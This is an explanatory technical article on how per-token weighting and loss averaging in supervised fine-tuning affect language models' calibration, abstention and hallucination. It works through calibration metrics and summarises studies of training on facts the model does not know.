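# How the weighting of tokens in supervised fine-tuning affects a language model's calibration

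## What supervised fine-tuning trains and what calibration measures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model to reproduce given answers to given prompts, token by token. The standard loss gives every token of a training answer the same weight. Critics argue that this rewards fluent answers over admissions of ignorance and overrides any internal signs that the model cannot recall a fact.

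Papers that make this complaint attribute the problem to different causes. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, write that standard SFT "implicitly rewards models for always providing an answer". They keep ordinary SFT but add questions about nonexistent terms, with answers that acknowledge the terms don't exist. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, instead blame training on one "hard" target token at each position, which they say can amplify overconfident imitation of unsupported claims, and they change the loss. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) makes a point similar to the one about overridden signals, arguing that fine-tuning can strengthen general shortcuts to a plausible answer until they override facts the model has memorised. Judging these claims requires knowing what the loss contains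 and which of several quantities each study measures as calibration.

### From next-token prediction to the SFT loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first produces one number $z_v$, called a logit, for each token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

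$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Pretraining fits the model's token probabilities to a very large body of text, and most of what the model can later recall comes from that stage. SFT then trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts with finished answers. SFT is rarely the last step. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes current pipelines in which reinforcement learning and a further distillation stage follow it. Overconfidence in a released model may therefore have sources other than SFT.

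Suppose a training prompt asks where and when a minor painter was born, and the training answer reads "She was born in Lyon in 1874." At each position the model receives the prompt together with the real earlier tokens of that answer, whatever it would have written itself. The target token is the token that the answer has at that position, and training raises its probability. "Lyon" and "1874" are fact tokens, since they commit the answer to something a reader could check. (A tokenizer may well split a year into two or more tokens; nothing here depends on that.) A mask leaves the prompt's own tokens out of the loss, because the aim is to train answers and not questions. With the mask and an explicit weight, the loss is

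$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\, w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the target token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 on answer tokens and 0 elsewhere. The token weight $w_t$ multiplies the loss at one position before the losses are added up. Standard SFT sets $w_t = 1$ throughout, which gives the equal per-token loss that the critics have in view. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, use the same general form to survey reweighting methods, with a second weight for each whole example.

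The quantity $-\log p$ is the cross-entropy at one position, also called log loss or negative log-likelihood. It is about 0.11 when the target token has probability 0.9, 0.69 at probability 0.5, and 4.61 at probability 0.01.

Even when every token has equal weight in the loss, less probable target tokens have more influence on training. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target token's logit is $p - 1$, so its magnitude is nearly ten times as large for a token at probability 0.01 as for one at 0.9. A low probability may mark a fact the model never learned, an unexpected turn of phrase, or a mistake in the data. The central objection to the standard loss in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* is that the strongest corrections go to the tokens whose reliability is most ambiguous.

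Giving each token equal weight does not give each claim equal weight. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, examined training answers to housing law questions and found that citation strings took up 81% of the total weight, while the legal answers themselves took up 5%. These are shares of weight, not of gradient. Once a model predicts a citation format almost perfectly, those tokens add little to the gradient, however many there are.

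Whether tokens get equal weight also depends on how the loss is averaged. The formula above weights them equally because it divides by the total number of answer tokens in the data. Averaging first within each answer and then across answers gives each token of a five-token answer forty times the weight of a token in a 200-token answer.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained on eight of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast chance of rain was between 40% and 49%. A single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated, because calibration is a property of a series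 of forecasts.

The usual summary number is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9 and ten with confidence 0.6, and six in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15, all of it from overconfidence in the first bin.

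ECE takes absolute values, so an ECE of 0.15 could equally come from underconfidence. It also depends on the choice of bins. If nine of the ten answers at 0.6 in the example were right, both gaps would be 0.3 with two bins, and ECE would be 0.30. With one wide bin, the twenty answers would have an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so ECE would be zero.

The most serious omission is that ECE takes no account of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the first example, a model that attached confidence 0.6 to all twenty answers would have an ECE of exactly zero, and its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, show the same thing on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. A predictor that gives every class probability 0.1 for every image scores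 an ECE of 0.000 with 10% accuracy. Their best neural network reached 93.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.100. (Their version of ECE compares the whole vector of probabilities, not only the top one, but the lesson carries over.)

They also report that ECE can change with the mix of inputs, which complicates any comparison between studies. In a synthetic test, they kept the model and the true probability of each label given the input fixed and changed only which inputs appeared. ECE changed considerably. A difference in ECE between two question sets may therefore reflect only the mix of questions, so a fair test of fine-tuning has to use the same questions before and after.

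### Four quantities that studies treat as calibration or honesty

*Token-level calibration* compares the probability of each possible next token with how often that token actually comes next. Ordinary ECE measures only the calibration of the most likely token, but a model that generates text by sampling draws on the whole distribution. Computing a separate ECE for every token in the vocabulary would cover the rest, but there is too little data to do this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Full-ECE* that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared in a test set of 5,000 sentences, and another 41% appeared at most ten times.

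Their metric, Full-ECE, pools the vocabulary. Every token at every position puts its probability into a common set of bins, and the metric compares average probability with the rate at which those tokens turned out to be the real next token. Multiplied out, each bin contributes

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{hits in the bin} - \text{sum of probabilities in the bin}\,\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of positions. Imagine a three-token vocabulary in which the model always gives probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the tokens really occur 60%, 0% and 40% of the time. Ordinary ECE is zero, because the top token is right as often as its probability implies. Full-ECE, with the three probabilities in separate bins, is 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 on two models. The relative standard deviation of Full-ECE was about 8%, against 41% and 45% for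 the class-by-class alternative.

Any token-level calibration figure has two limitations. First, it judges correctness against the text, so a model that has learned to repeat a popular myth as often as people do counts as calibrated. Second, fact tokens are a small minority, so the pooled error can be low even when the model is badly calibrated on facts. If 95 of every 100 tokens have a gap of 0.01, the other five are fact tokens with a gap of 0.40, and the two groups fall in different bins, the pooled error is only about 0.03.

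*Answer-level calibration* is how closely the confidence attached to a complete answer matches the chance that the answer is true. Multiplying the token probabilities gives only the probability of one exact string, and an answer can be worded in several ways. If a model puts probability 0.5 on "Canberra" and 0.5 on "It is Canberra," its total probability for the answer is 1. Researchers therefore need to group equivalent answers, for example by sampling many responses and counting how often they agree, and their results depend partly on how they do this.

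*Confidence stated in words* is the model's written statement of how sure it is of its answer, such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates these words as ordinary tokens, so a training set can teach them as a writing style. Nothing in the SFT loss makes the written figure match the probability the model assigns to its answer.

*Abstention*, or declining to answer (for instance by saying "I don't know"), is an action, and how often a model should do it depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) demonstrates this in a reinforcement learning experiment with two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed at random, while models trained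 under the second increasingly abstained. Both behaviors make sense, because a blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Under the second scheme, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%. A model that guesses may therefore have the same knowledge as one that abstains, and counting "I don't know" answers can't show whether two models differ in knowledge or only in how they were rewarded.

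A better way to measure abstention is to report both coverage, the share of questions answered, and accuracy on those questions. *Sufficient Context* (2024) plots one against the other as the threshold for answering changes. A FAR.AI talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, raises the degenerate case of a model that always says "I don't know". Reporting both numbers guards against this case because the model's coverage is zero, even though it makes no false claims.

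Suppose two hypothetical models are given the same 100 questions, half of them on familiar facts. Model A answers all of them. On the familiar half, its computed confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right. On the other half, its computed confidence is 0.2 and it gets 10 right. It writes "I am 95% sure" after every answer. Model B answers only the familiar half and gets 45 of the 50 right. Its computed confidence is 0.99, and it writes "I am 90% sure" after each answer.

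| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-level ECE, from computed confidence | 0 | 0.09 |
| Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 0.40 | 0 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 55% | 90% |

Model A has perfectly calibrated probabilities but misleads its users in half of its sentences. Model B is more useful to someone who reads only the text, although its computed probabilities are overconfident. An engineer with access to the probabilities could make Model A abstain below 0.5 and get Model B's coverage and accuracy without retraining. A study that finds "better calibration" after a change to the loss could be describing either model, depending on what it measured.

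### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the average penalty, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that log loss is strictly proper. Suppose that in some context the next token is "A" 70% of the time and "B" otherwise. The expected log loss is 0.61 for a model that gives "A" probability 0.7, 0.76 for one that gives it 0.9, and 0.69 for one that gives it 0.5. A penalty equal to one minus the probability of the token that occurred is not proper, because its average here is lowest when the model gives "A" probability 1, which rewards overconfidence.

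With every weight at 1, SFT applies a strictly proper rule at every answer token, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the standard loss inherently favours overconfidence. A low loss does not prove good calibration, however, because a proper score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic caution that complex models can reach a low loss through high accuracy. Reflecting both is also an advantage over ECE, which can be perfect for a predictor that cannot tell cases apart. The uninformative CIFAR-10 predictor had a perfect ECE but a log loss of 2.303, against 0.355 for the best network.

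A proper loss is minimized by the true probabilities only on average over the source of the training answers, and a model can still become overconfident in three ways. First, some choices of token weight move the minimum away from the true probabilities. Second, the training answers may be more assertive than the model's knowledge warrants, and a model that copies them faithfully will be too assertive as well. Third, because a fine-tuning set is finite, the model can overfit. If a prompt occurs only once, the loss on that example keeps falling until the probability of its single answer reaches 1, even if careful writers would have disagreed about what to put. This can happen even with ordinary weights and good answers.

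## Whether equal weight per token favours fluent answers over "I don't know"

Critics of equal token weights reason roughly as follows:

1. Most tokens of a training answer carry wording, and only a few carry facts.
2. The standard loss gives every answer token the same weight.
3. Training therefore lowers the loss mainly by making the model more fluent.
4. Admitting ignorance earns nothing in this process, so the model learns to answer fluently whether or not it can recall the facts.

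Published versions of this argument tend to give only part of it. Li, Larson and Leach (2026) write in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* that uniform weighting lets frequent, low-information tokens dominate learning, but their concern is verbatim memorisation. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel remark that SFT rewards constant answering, which is the argument's conclusion, without giving the arithmetic behind it.

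The claim about token counts holds for ordinary prose. "She was born in Lyon in 1874" has two fact tokens among about eight. A list of dates, however, is mostly facts, and the count also depends on what is considered a fact. Xu and colleagues mark entities and numbers together with their predicates, which would include "was born" as well as the place and the year.

### Equal weight and unequal gradient

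Equal weight per token is weak evidence that training favours fluent answers over "I don't know". Tokens of equal weight can differ greatly in their influence on training, because the gradient on a target token's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token.

An invented answer about the minor painter might have 40 tokens. The model predicts the 37 wording tokens with probability 0.95 each, and the three fact tokens, which it does not know, with probability 0.02 each.

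| | 37 wording tokens | 3 unknown fact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Sum of $1 - p$ | 1.85 | 2.94 |
| Sum of the losses | 1.90 | 11.74 |

This example is illustrative, not measured, but it shows how much tokens' share of the weight can differ from their influence on training. The fact tokens hold 7.5% of the weight but account for 61% of the gradient on the target logits. Perfect fluency would reduce the total loss of 13.63 by only 1.90. The gradient here pushes the model most strongly towards stating facts it can't recall.

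Critics may still be right that such training produces confident errors, but the cause would be that unknown facts have too much influence, whereas the critics argue they have too little. Multiplying the weight of the three fact tokens by five would then be the wrong remedy, because it would raise their sum from 2.94 to 14.7 and push the model harder to assert what it does not know.

The example optimistically assumes that all the wording is predictable. If three of the 37 wording tokens were unusual turns of phrase at probability 0.1, the wording would contribute 4.4 and outweigh the facts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, found that most low-probability tokens in reference answers were interchangeable wording, while core tokens clustered at high probabilities. They had one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, label the tokens as core or trivial, and computed each token's probability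 with another, Qwen3-4B-Base. They say that this pattern holds mainly for reasoning and mathematics, which makes sense because a step in a derivation often follows from the earlier text and a painter's year of birth does not.

The size of a token's gradient on the logits also doesn't determine the size of its gradient on the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that the parameter gradient has length at least $\gamma(1-p)$, provided that small parameter changes can move the logits in every direction, with $\gamma$ measuring how easily. They conclude that less probable tokens inevitably produce larger parameter gradients, but a lower bound can't establish this, because a probable token's gradient may be far above its own bound. The condition also fails in a common form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. If the final matrix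 that produces the logits stays frozen, the logits can move in far fewer directions than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

Thousands of answers across a data set also share the same phrases, so the gradients for those phrases add up, while the gradients for unrelated facts mostly do not. Fluency may well therefore dominate the gradient early in training. Its share then shrinks as the model learns the phrases, while the unknown facts remain to be learned.

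### Short refusals among long answers

Token weights affect abstention through response length. The first few tokens usually determine whether a response becomes an answer or a refusal; for example, "know" is nearly certain after "I don't".

Suppose a batch holds nine 200-token answers and one 10-token refusal. Token averaging, which the standard formula uses, gives the refusal 0.55% of the total weight, because it has 10 of the 1,810 tokens. Sequence averaging, which averages within each response first, gives it 10%.

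Token averaging is less harmful to refusals than these shares suggest, because nearly all the weight of the long answers falls on tokens that come after the model has decided whether to answer or refuse. At the first token there are ten targets, one from each response, and token averaging weights them equally. If nothing in the prompts reveals which one gets the refusal, the loss at that position is lowest when the model gives a refusal a probability of 10%, its rate in the data.

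Sequence averaging moves this minimum. Every token of the refusal now carries a weight of 1/10, and every token of a long answer carries 1/200, before the common division by ten responses. The probability of starting a refusal that gives the lowest loss becomes

$$\frac{1 \times \frac{1}{10}}{1 \times \frac{1}{10} + 9 \times \frac{1}{200}} \approx 0.69$$

A model fitted this way would start a refusal 69% of the time on questions where 10% of the training answers are refusals. *Length Value Model* (2026) gives the general result for a model that predicts how much text remains. A weight that depends only on the text so far doesn't affect the best prediction, but a weight of one over the total length does, because it depends on what comes later.

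Token averaging can still put refusals at a disadvantage in a short training run. If the prompts show which questions call for a refusal, the correct behaviour minimises both averages, but the model has to learn when to refuse from examples that carry very little of the total weight. The long answers may change the shared parameters much more before training stops.

The result of token averaging depends on batch size. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) points out that the token count of a batch of varied responses is random, so dividing by it changes the expected objective. In the example above, token averaging and sequence averaging are identical with one response per batch, and both lead to 69%. With two randomly drawn responses per batch, token averaging leads to about 27%, and this approaches 10% as batches grow. Dividing by a fixed number removes this dependence. *Reinforcement Learning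 from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one such rule, dividing by the maximum response length.

Most discussion of the two averages concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scored samples of its own text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differ only in the averaging. One drifts towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones. The paper attributes a bias towards length to the common default. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open-source reinforcement learning system, reports by contrast that sequence averaging let responses grow too long because it penalised gibberish in very long samples too weakly. That explanation doesn't apply to SFT, which has no bad samples to penalise.

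In *Learning When to Think* (2026), a model chooses between a brief mode and a long reasoning mode. This is the closest parallel to refusing, since a refusal is an extreme case of a brief mode. Sequence averaging would give tokens in the long mode weaker gradients and bias learning away from that mode, which handles the hardest problems, so the method uses token averaging.

*LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), which trains a model for text and images, reports SFT samples whose lengths differ by up to a factor of 100. Token averaging let long samples dominate the gradient and sequence averaging encouraged brevity, so the paper uses weights between the two. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) uses token averaging to keep long outputs from losing influence. All of this evidence is about length, so applying it to refusals is an inference. A direct test would fine-tune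 one model twice on the same mixture of answers and refusals, change only the averaging, and compare refusal rates on questions that the model can and can't answer.

### Training answers that never admit ignorance

A simpler objection to the conclusion that SFT doesn't reward admitting ignorance is that the loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the training answer, whatever that answer is. If the answer is "I don't know" and its first token has probability 0.01, the gradient on that token's logit has size 0.99, the same as for any other target token with that probability. On this view the problem lies in the training data, because if none of its answers admit ignorance, no choice of positive weights can add one that does.

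Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel provide the most direct evidence. They compared 400 pairs of LoRA fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, with the same settings and number of examples within each pair. In one run of each pair, they replaced 12.9% of the general instruction data with their own questions about nonexistent terms, mixed with questions about real ones. Scores on held-out questions of this kind rose by a median of 25% to 26% for the Gemma models, but only 0.2% to 1.2% for the Llama models. FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy in generated text, rose by less than 1% in every case.

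Explicit refusals on questions about real terms also rose, by up to 1.8%, although the models less often ignored the terms altogether. Safety scores fell by about 2% for the two models without earlier instruction tuning. So changing the training answers can alter how often a model admits ignorance without changing the form of the loss. The weak result for Llama suggests that such data does not work equally well for all models. Recognising an invented term is also easier than noticing that one has forgotten a real painter's year of birth.

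### Kalai and colleagues on guessing and grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang give an explanation other than token weighting. They argue that pretraining produces errors for statistical reasons, and that errors persist afterwards because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

The pretraining half compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid responses and $E$ the set of plausible errors. One can turn a language model into a classifier by calling a response valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$. The test set is half real text, which the authors assume to be valid, and half errors drawn uniformly from $E$. The model's own rate of generating errors then satisfies

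$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold, as the gap between the probability that the model puts on responses above it and the share of real text that falls there. If $\delta$ is not zero, rescaling those probabilities would lower the log loss, so ordinary training tends to make $\delta$ small. A calibrated model must therefore make errors wherever it can't separate true statements from false ones.

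This also limits the data objection, because adding refusals at random does not teach a model to refuse when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose the answer is a correct date for 80% of the birthday questions in a training set and "I don't know" for the other 20%, chosen at random. For a person who never appears in the data, the prediction with the lowest expected loss assigns 20% probability to "I don't know" and spreads the other 80% over the possible dates, nearly all of which are wrong.

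Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for facts of this kind. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Their theorem guarantees less than this, because its correction terms lower the bound to about 8% with a million training examples and to 18% with 100 million, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

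The second half concerns grading. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability $q$ of being right scores $q$ on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined, nine use this kind of grading, and the other, WildBench, gives only partial credit for abstaining.

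Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $q > t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula) and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. A model that answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold has what the authors call behavioural calibration.

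The grading argument is sound, but it does not apply directly to token weights. The SFT loss contains no grader and gives no credit for a confident but wrong year of birth. Binary tests can affect SFT indirectly, when developers choose training data or model versions by benchmark score. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also treats the standard loss as a source of calibration, and reprints plots in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it. The paper's case about post-training rests on incentives and a survey of benchmarks. It includes no experiment that trains models under different grading rules to measure how much guessing each one produces.

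### Shifting weight from wording to content

Some researchers have changed the token weights directly. Li and colleagues use TF-IDF, a statistic from document search that scores a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. Their weight for a token, before they rescale the weights to average 1, is

$$w' = \text{tf} \times \left(\ln\frac{1+N}{1+\text{df}} + 1\right)$$

where tf counts the token's occurrences in its own sequence and df counts how many of the last $N$ sequences contain it. With $N = 128$, which matches their batches of eight and a buffer of 16 batches, the factor in brackets is 1 for a token found in every sequence and 5.17 for a token found in only one.

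The formula does not reliably give facts more weight. If "the" occurs ten times in a passage, it gets a weight of 10, while a year that occurs once gets 5.17. Because the weight depends on which token comes next, the loss is also no longer lowest at the true probabilities. If a sentence continues equally often with a rare name at weight 5.17 and a common word at weight 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the name a probability of 0.84 rather than 0.5. That could make a model more confident in specific claims than the data justify.

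Li and colleagues tested memorisation by inserting 100 passages, ten times each, into a corpus of 20,000 sequences. Across five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, all fine-tuned with LoRA, the longest copied stretch shrank by 14% on average. When they trained all the parameters of the smallest model, it shrank from 8.3 tokens to 3.5. Perplexity on unseen text, a transformation of log loss, improved in five of six configurations, so there is no sign of general damage to the probabilities. On questions about a supplied passage, exact-match accuracy fell in all six, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Li and colleagues regard these drops as noise, but six differences in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 32 tries. They did not measure calibration or abstention.

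ProFit ignores improbable tokens, whereas TF-IDF weighting tends to emphasise rare ones. Liu and colleagues give a token weight 1 if the current model assigns it a probability above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They trained on 2,000 examples and tested science questions, mathematics and instruction following. Average accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base was 52.3% with ProFit, against 41.4% with standard SFT. Much of that gain came from avoiding the damage done by standard SFT, which cut the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 82.5% to 55.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B the average rose only from 26.7% to 27.0%, and accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 23.3% to 21.4%.

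These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the model became better calibrated or more willing to abstain. In the 40-token illustration, a threshold of 0.1 would remove all three unknown facts from training, which is desirable if the aim is to reduce confident errors. But known facts that are rare can also fall below the threshold. The paper suggests this happens with rare names, as a possible reason why scores on the science questions decline as the threshold rises. A model that seldom refuses would also give the first token of "I don't know" a probability below 0.1. ProFit would then skip that token and train only on the more predictable words after it, so the model would learn how to finish a refusal but not when to start one.

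## What happens when training answers contain facts the model does not know

A model can assign a low probability to a token even when it knows the fact. Studies of unfamiliar training examples therefore test the model's recall before fine-tuning, usually by asking it the same question many times and comparing its answers with the correct one.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts by how well a model knew them, using short questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" that the model had to answer without documents. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they collected one greedy answer (the most probable token at every step) and 16 random samples, making 170 answers per question. They call a fact HighlyKnown if every greedy answer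 is right, MaybeKnown if only some are, and WeaklyKnown if only random samples are right. A fact is Unknown if all 170 answers are wrong, which was true of 36% of the facts in their data. The Unknown label seems to work, because no fine-tuned model in their comparison of these categories answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

Other studies use measures that take less computation, such as the number of wrong answers among 12 samples or the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. Sampling tests only whether the model can produce a fact when asked, so it can't distinguish a fact the model fails to retrieve from one it never stored. Telling them apart requires probing the model's internal signals.

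### Learning to answer when recall fails

Suppose the model has nothing stored about the minor painter, and the training answer gives her birthplace as Lyon. The loss falls only if "Lyon" becomes more probable. The model can memorise her birthplace, but that takes many passes through the data. Training can lower the loss much sooner, and on all such examples at once, by making the model name a plausible city whenever it can't recall a birthplace. The model then does the same when it can't recall the birthplace asked for in a new question.

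*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* gives a formula for this "blind guess". It is the single distribution of responses that does best on all unfamiliar examples at once:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to example $i$. Under log loss, the minimum is simply the mix of answers that the unfamiliar examples have.

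The paper tests the prediction on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the unfamiliar examples had only B and C as answers, in equal numbers. As test questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model trained on the first set approached 25% for each letter, and those from the model trained on the second approached 50% each for B and C.

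In another test, a model was trained on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar ones. It then gave that response more often as questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned without regard to familiarity. Its refusals did not depend on what it knew, which is consistent with the earlier argument about random refusals.

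A model that makes this blind guess has calibrated probabilities, like the uninformative predictor on CIFAR-10. It seems overconfident to readers because the training answers taught it to pick one letter and state it without hedging.

### Damage to facts the model already knew

Gekhman and colleagues found that training on Unknown facts also harmed performance on questions the model could already answer, which a habit of guessing where recall fails should not do. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on data sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They stopped training either early, when accuracy on separate development questions peaked (after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the data), or after 50 epochs, when the model had fitted every training example. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly with early stopping, but only 55.8%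 after 50 epochs.

Timing matters this much because models fit Unknown examples far more slowly than known ones. With early stopping, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs the same examples did clear harm, which grew with their share of the data. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern in a regression for test accuracy in percent:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

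Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that kind that the model has fitted so far. If half the training set is Unknown, fitting all the Unknown examples should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Models fit more Unknown facts as training goes on, so the regression alone can't separate the effect of these facts from that of long training. Comparison with the runs without Unknown examples can separate them, because those runs lost very little accuracy over the same 50 epochs. Unfamiliar answers and overfitting therefore reduce accuracy together here. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact from other facts, so it can fit one only by memorising it.

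Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose to 61.8% and stayed there through 50 epochs. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the questions, so it got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. Without relabelling, the model got 43% right and 57% wrong. Relabelling thus removed most of the errors but also some correct answers.

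Training only on the best-known facts is not ideal either. With early stopping, a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts reached 40.5% accuracy, against 43.6% for one trained on MaybeKnown facts. The second model seems to have learned to retrieve facts that it recalled less reliably.

Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at seven types of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where a place is could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers in general.

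### Interference between new and stored facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in a later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They argue that fine-tuning causes hallucinations mainly through forgetting, because new facts disturb the stored facts that most resemble them. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts. With only known facts in training, accuracy ended at 96%. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but their accuracy fell only to about 85%.

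Kaplan and colleagues tested whether training on unknown facts lowers accuracy by making the model forget what it knew or by giving it a habit of stating things it does not know. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both conditions, so both trained it to state things it could not have known. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the model learned a million name-like places, but never by more than 4 points with random codes, however many it learned.

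With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 for names with two tokens replaced by code, 7.2 for names with one token replaced, and 10.3 for full names. Before any fine-tuning, the base model's internal representations of these names resembled those of real cities in the same order, least for pure codes and most for full names.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector $k$ and each possible answer a vector $u$. A training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

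$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the similarity of the two names' vectors. A random code has a much less similar vector, so it does little damage.

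The experiment is strong evidence that the model doesn't learn to guess indiscriminately, and that new facts don't displace old ones for lack of room. It doesn't rule out a narrower habit. Random codes are easy to tell from real names, so a model might learn to guess only after a code. The blind-guess hypothesis predicts this kind of selectivity, since Milan is a familiar name. The test also covers only questions that the model could answer beforehand, whereas the habit is supposed to appear on questions that it couldn't.

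### Self-distillation as a test and a remedy

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy, self-distillation, penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{earlier}}\,\|\,p_\theta\bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The earlier copy has trained for one epoch on known facts, so it has learned the answer format but no new facts. With this penalty, accuracy on the held-out known facts ended at 90.8% instead of 78.0%, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, against 94.6% under standard SFT. With LoRA and several penalties on the parameters, accuracy on the held-out known facts ended between 80% and 83% at their best settings.

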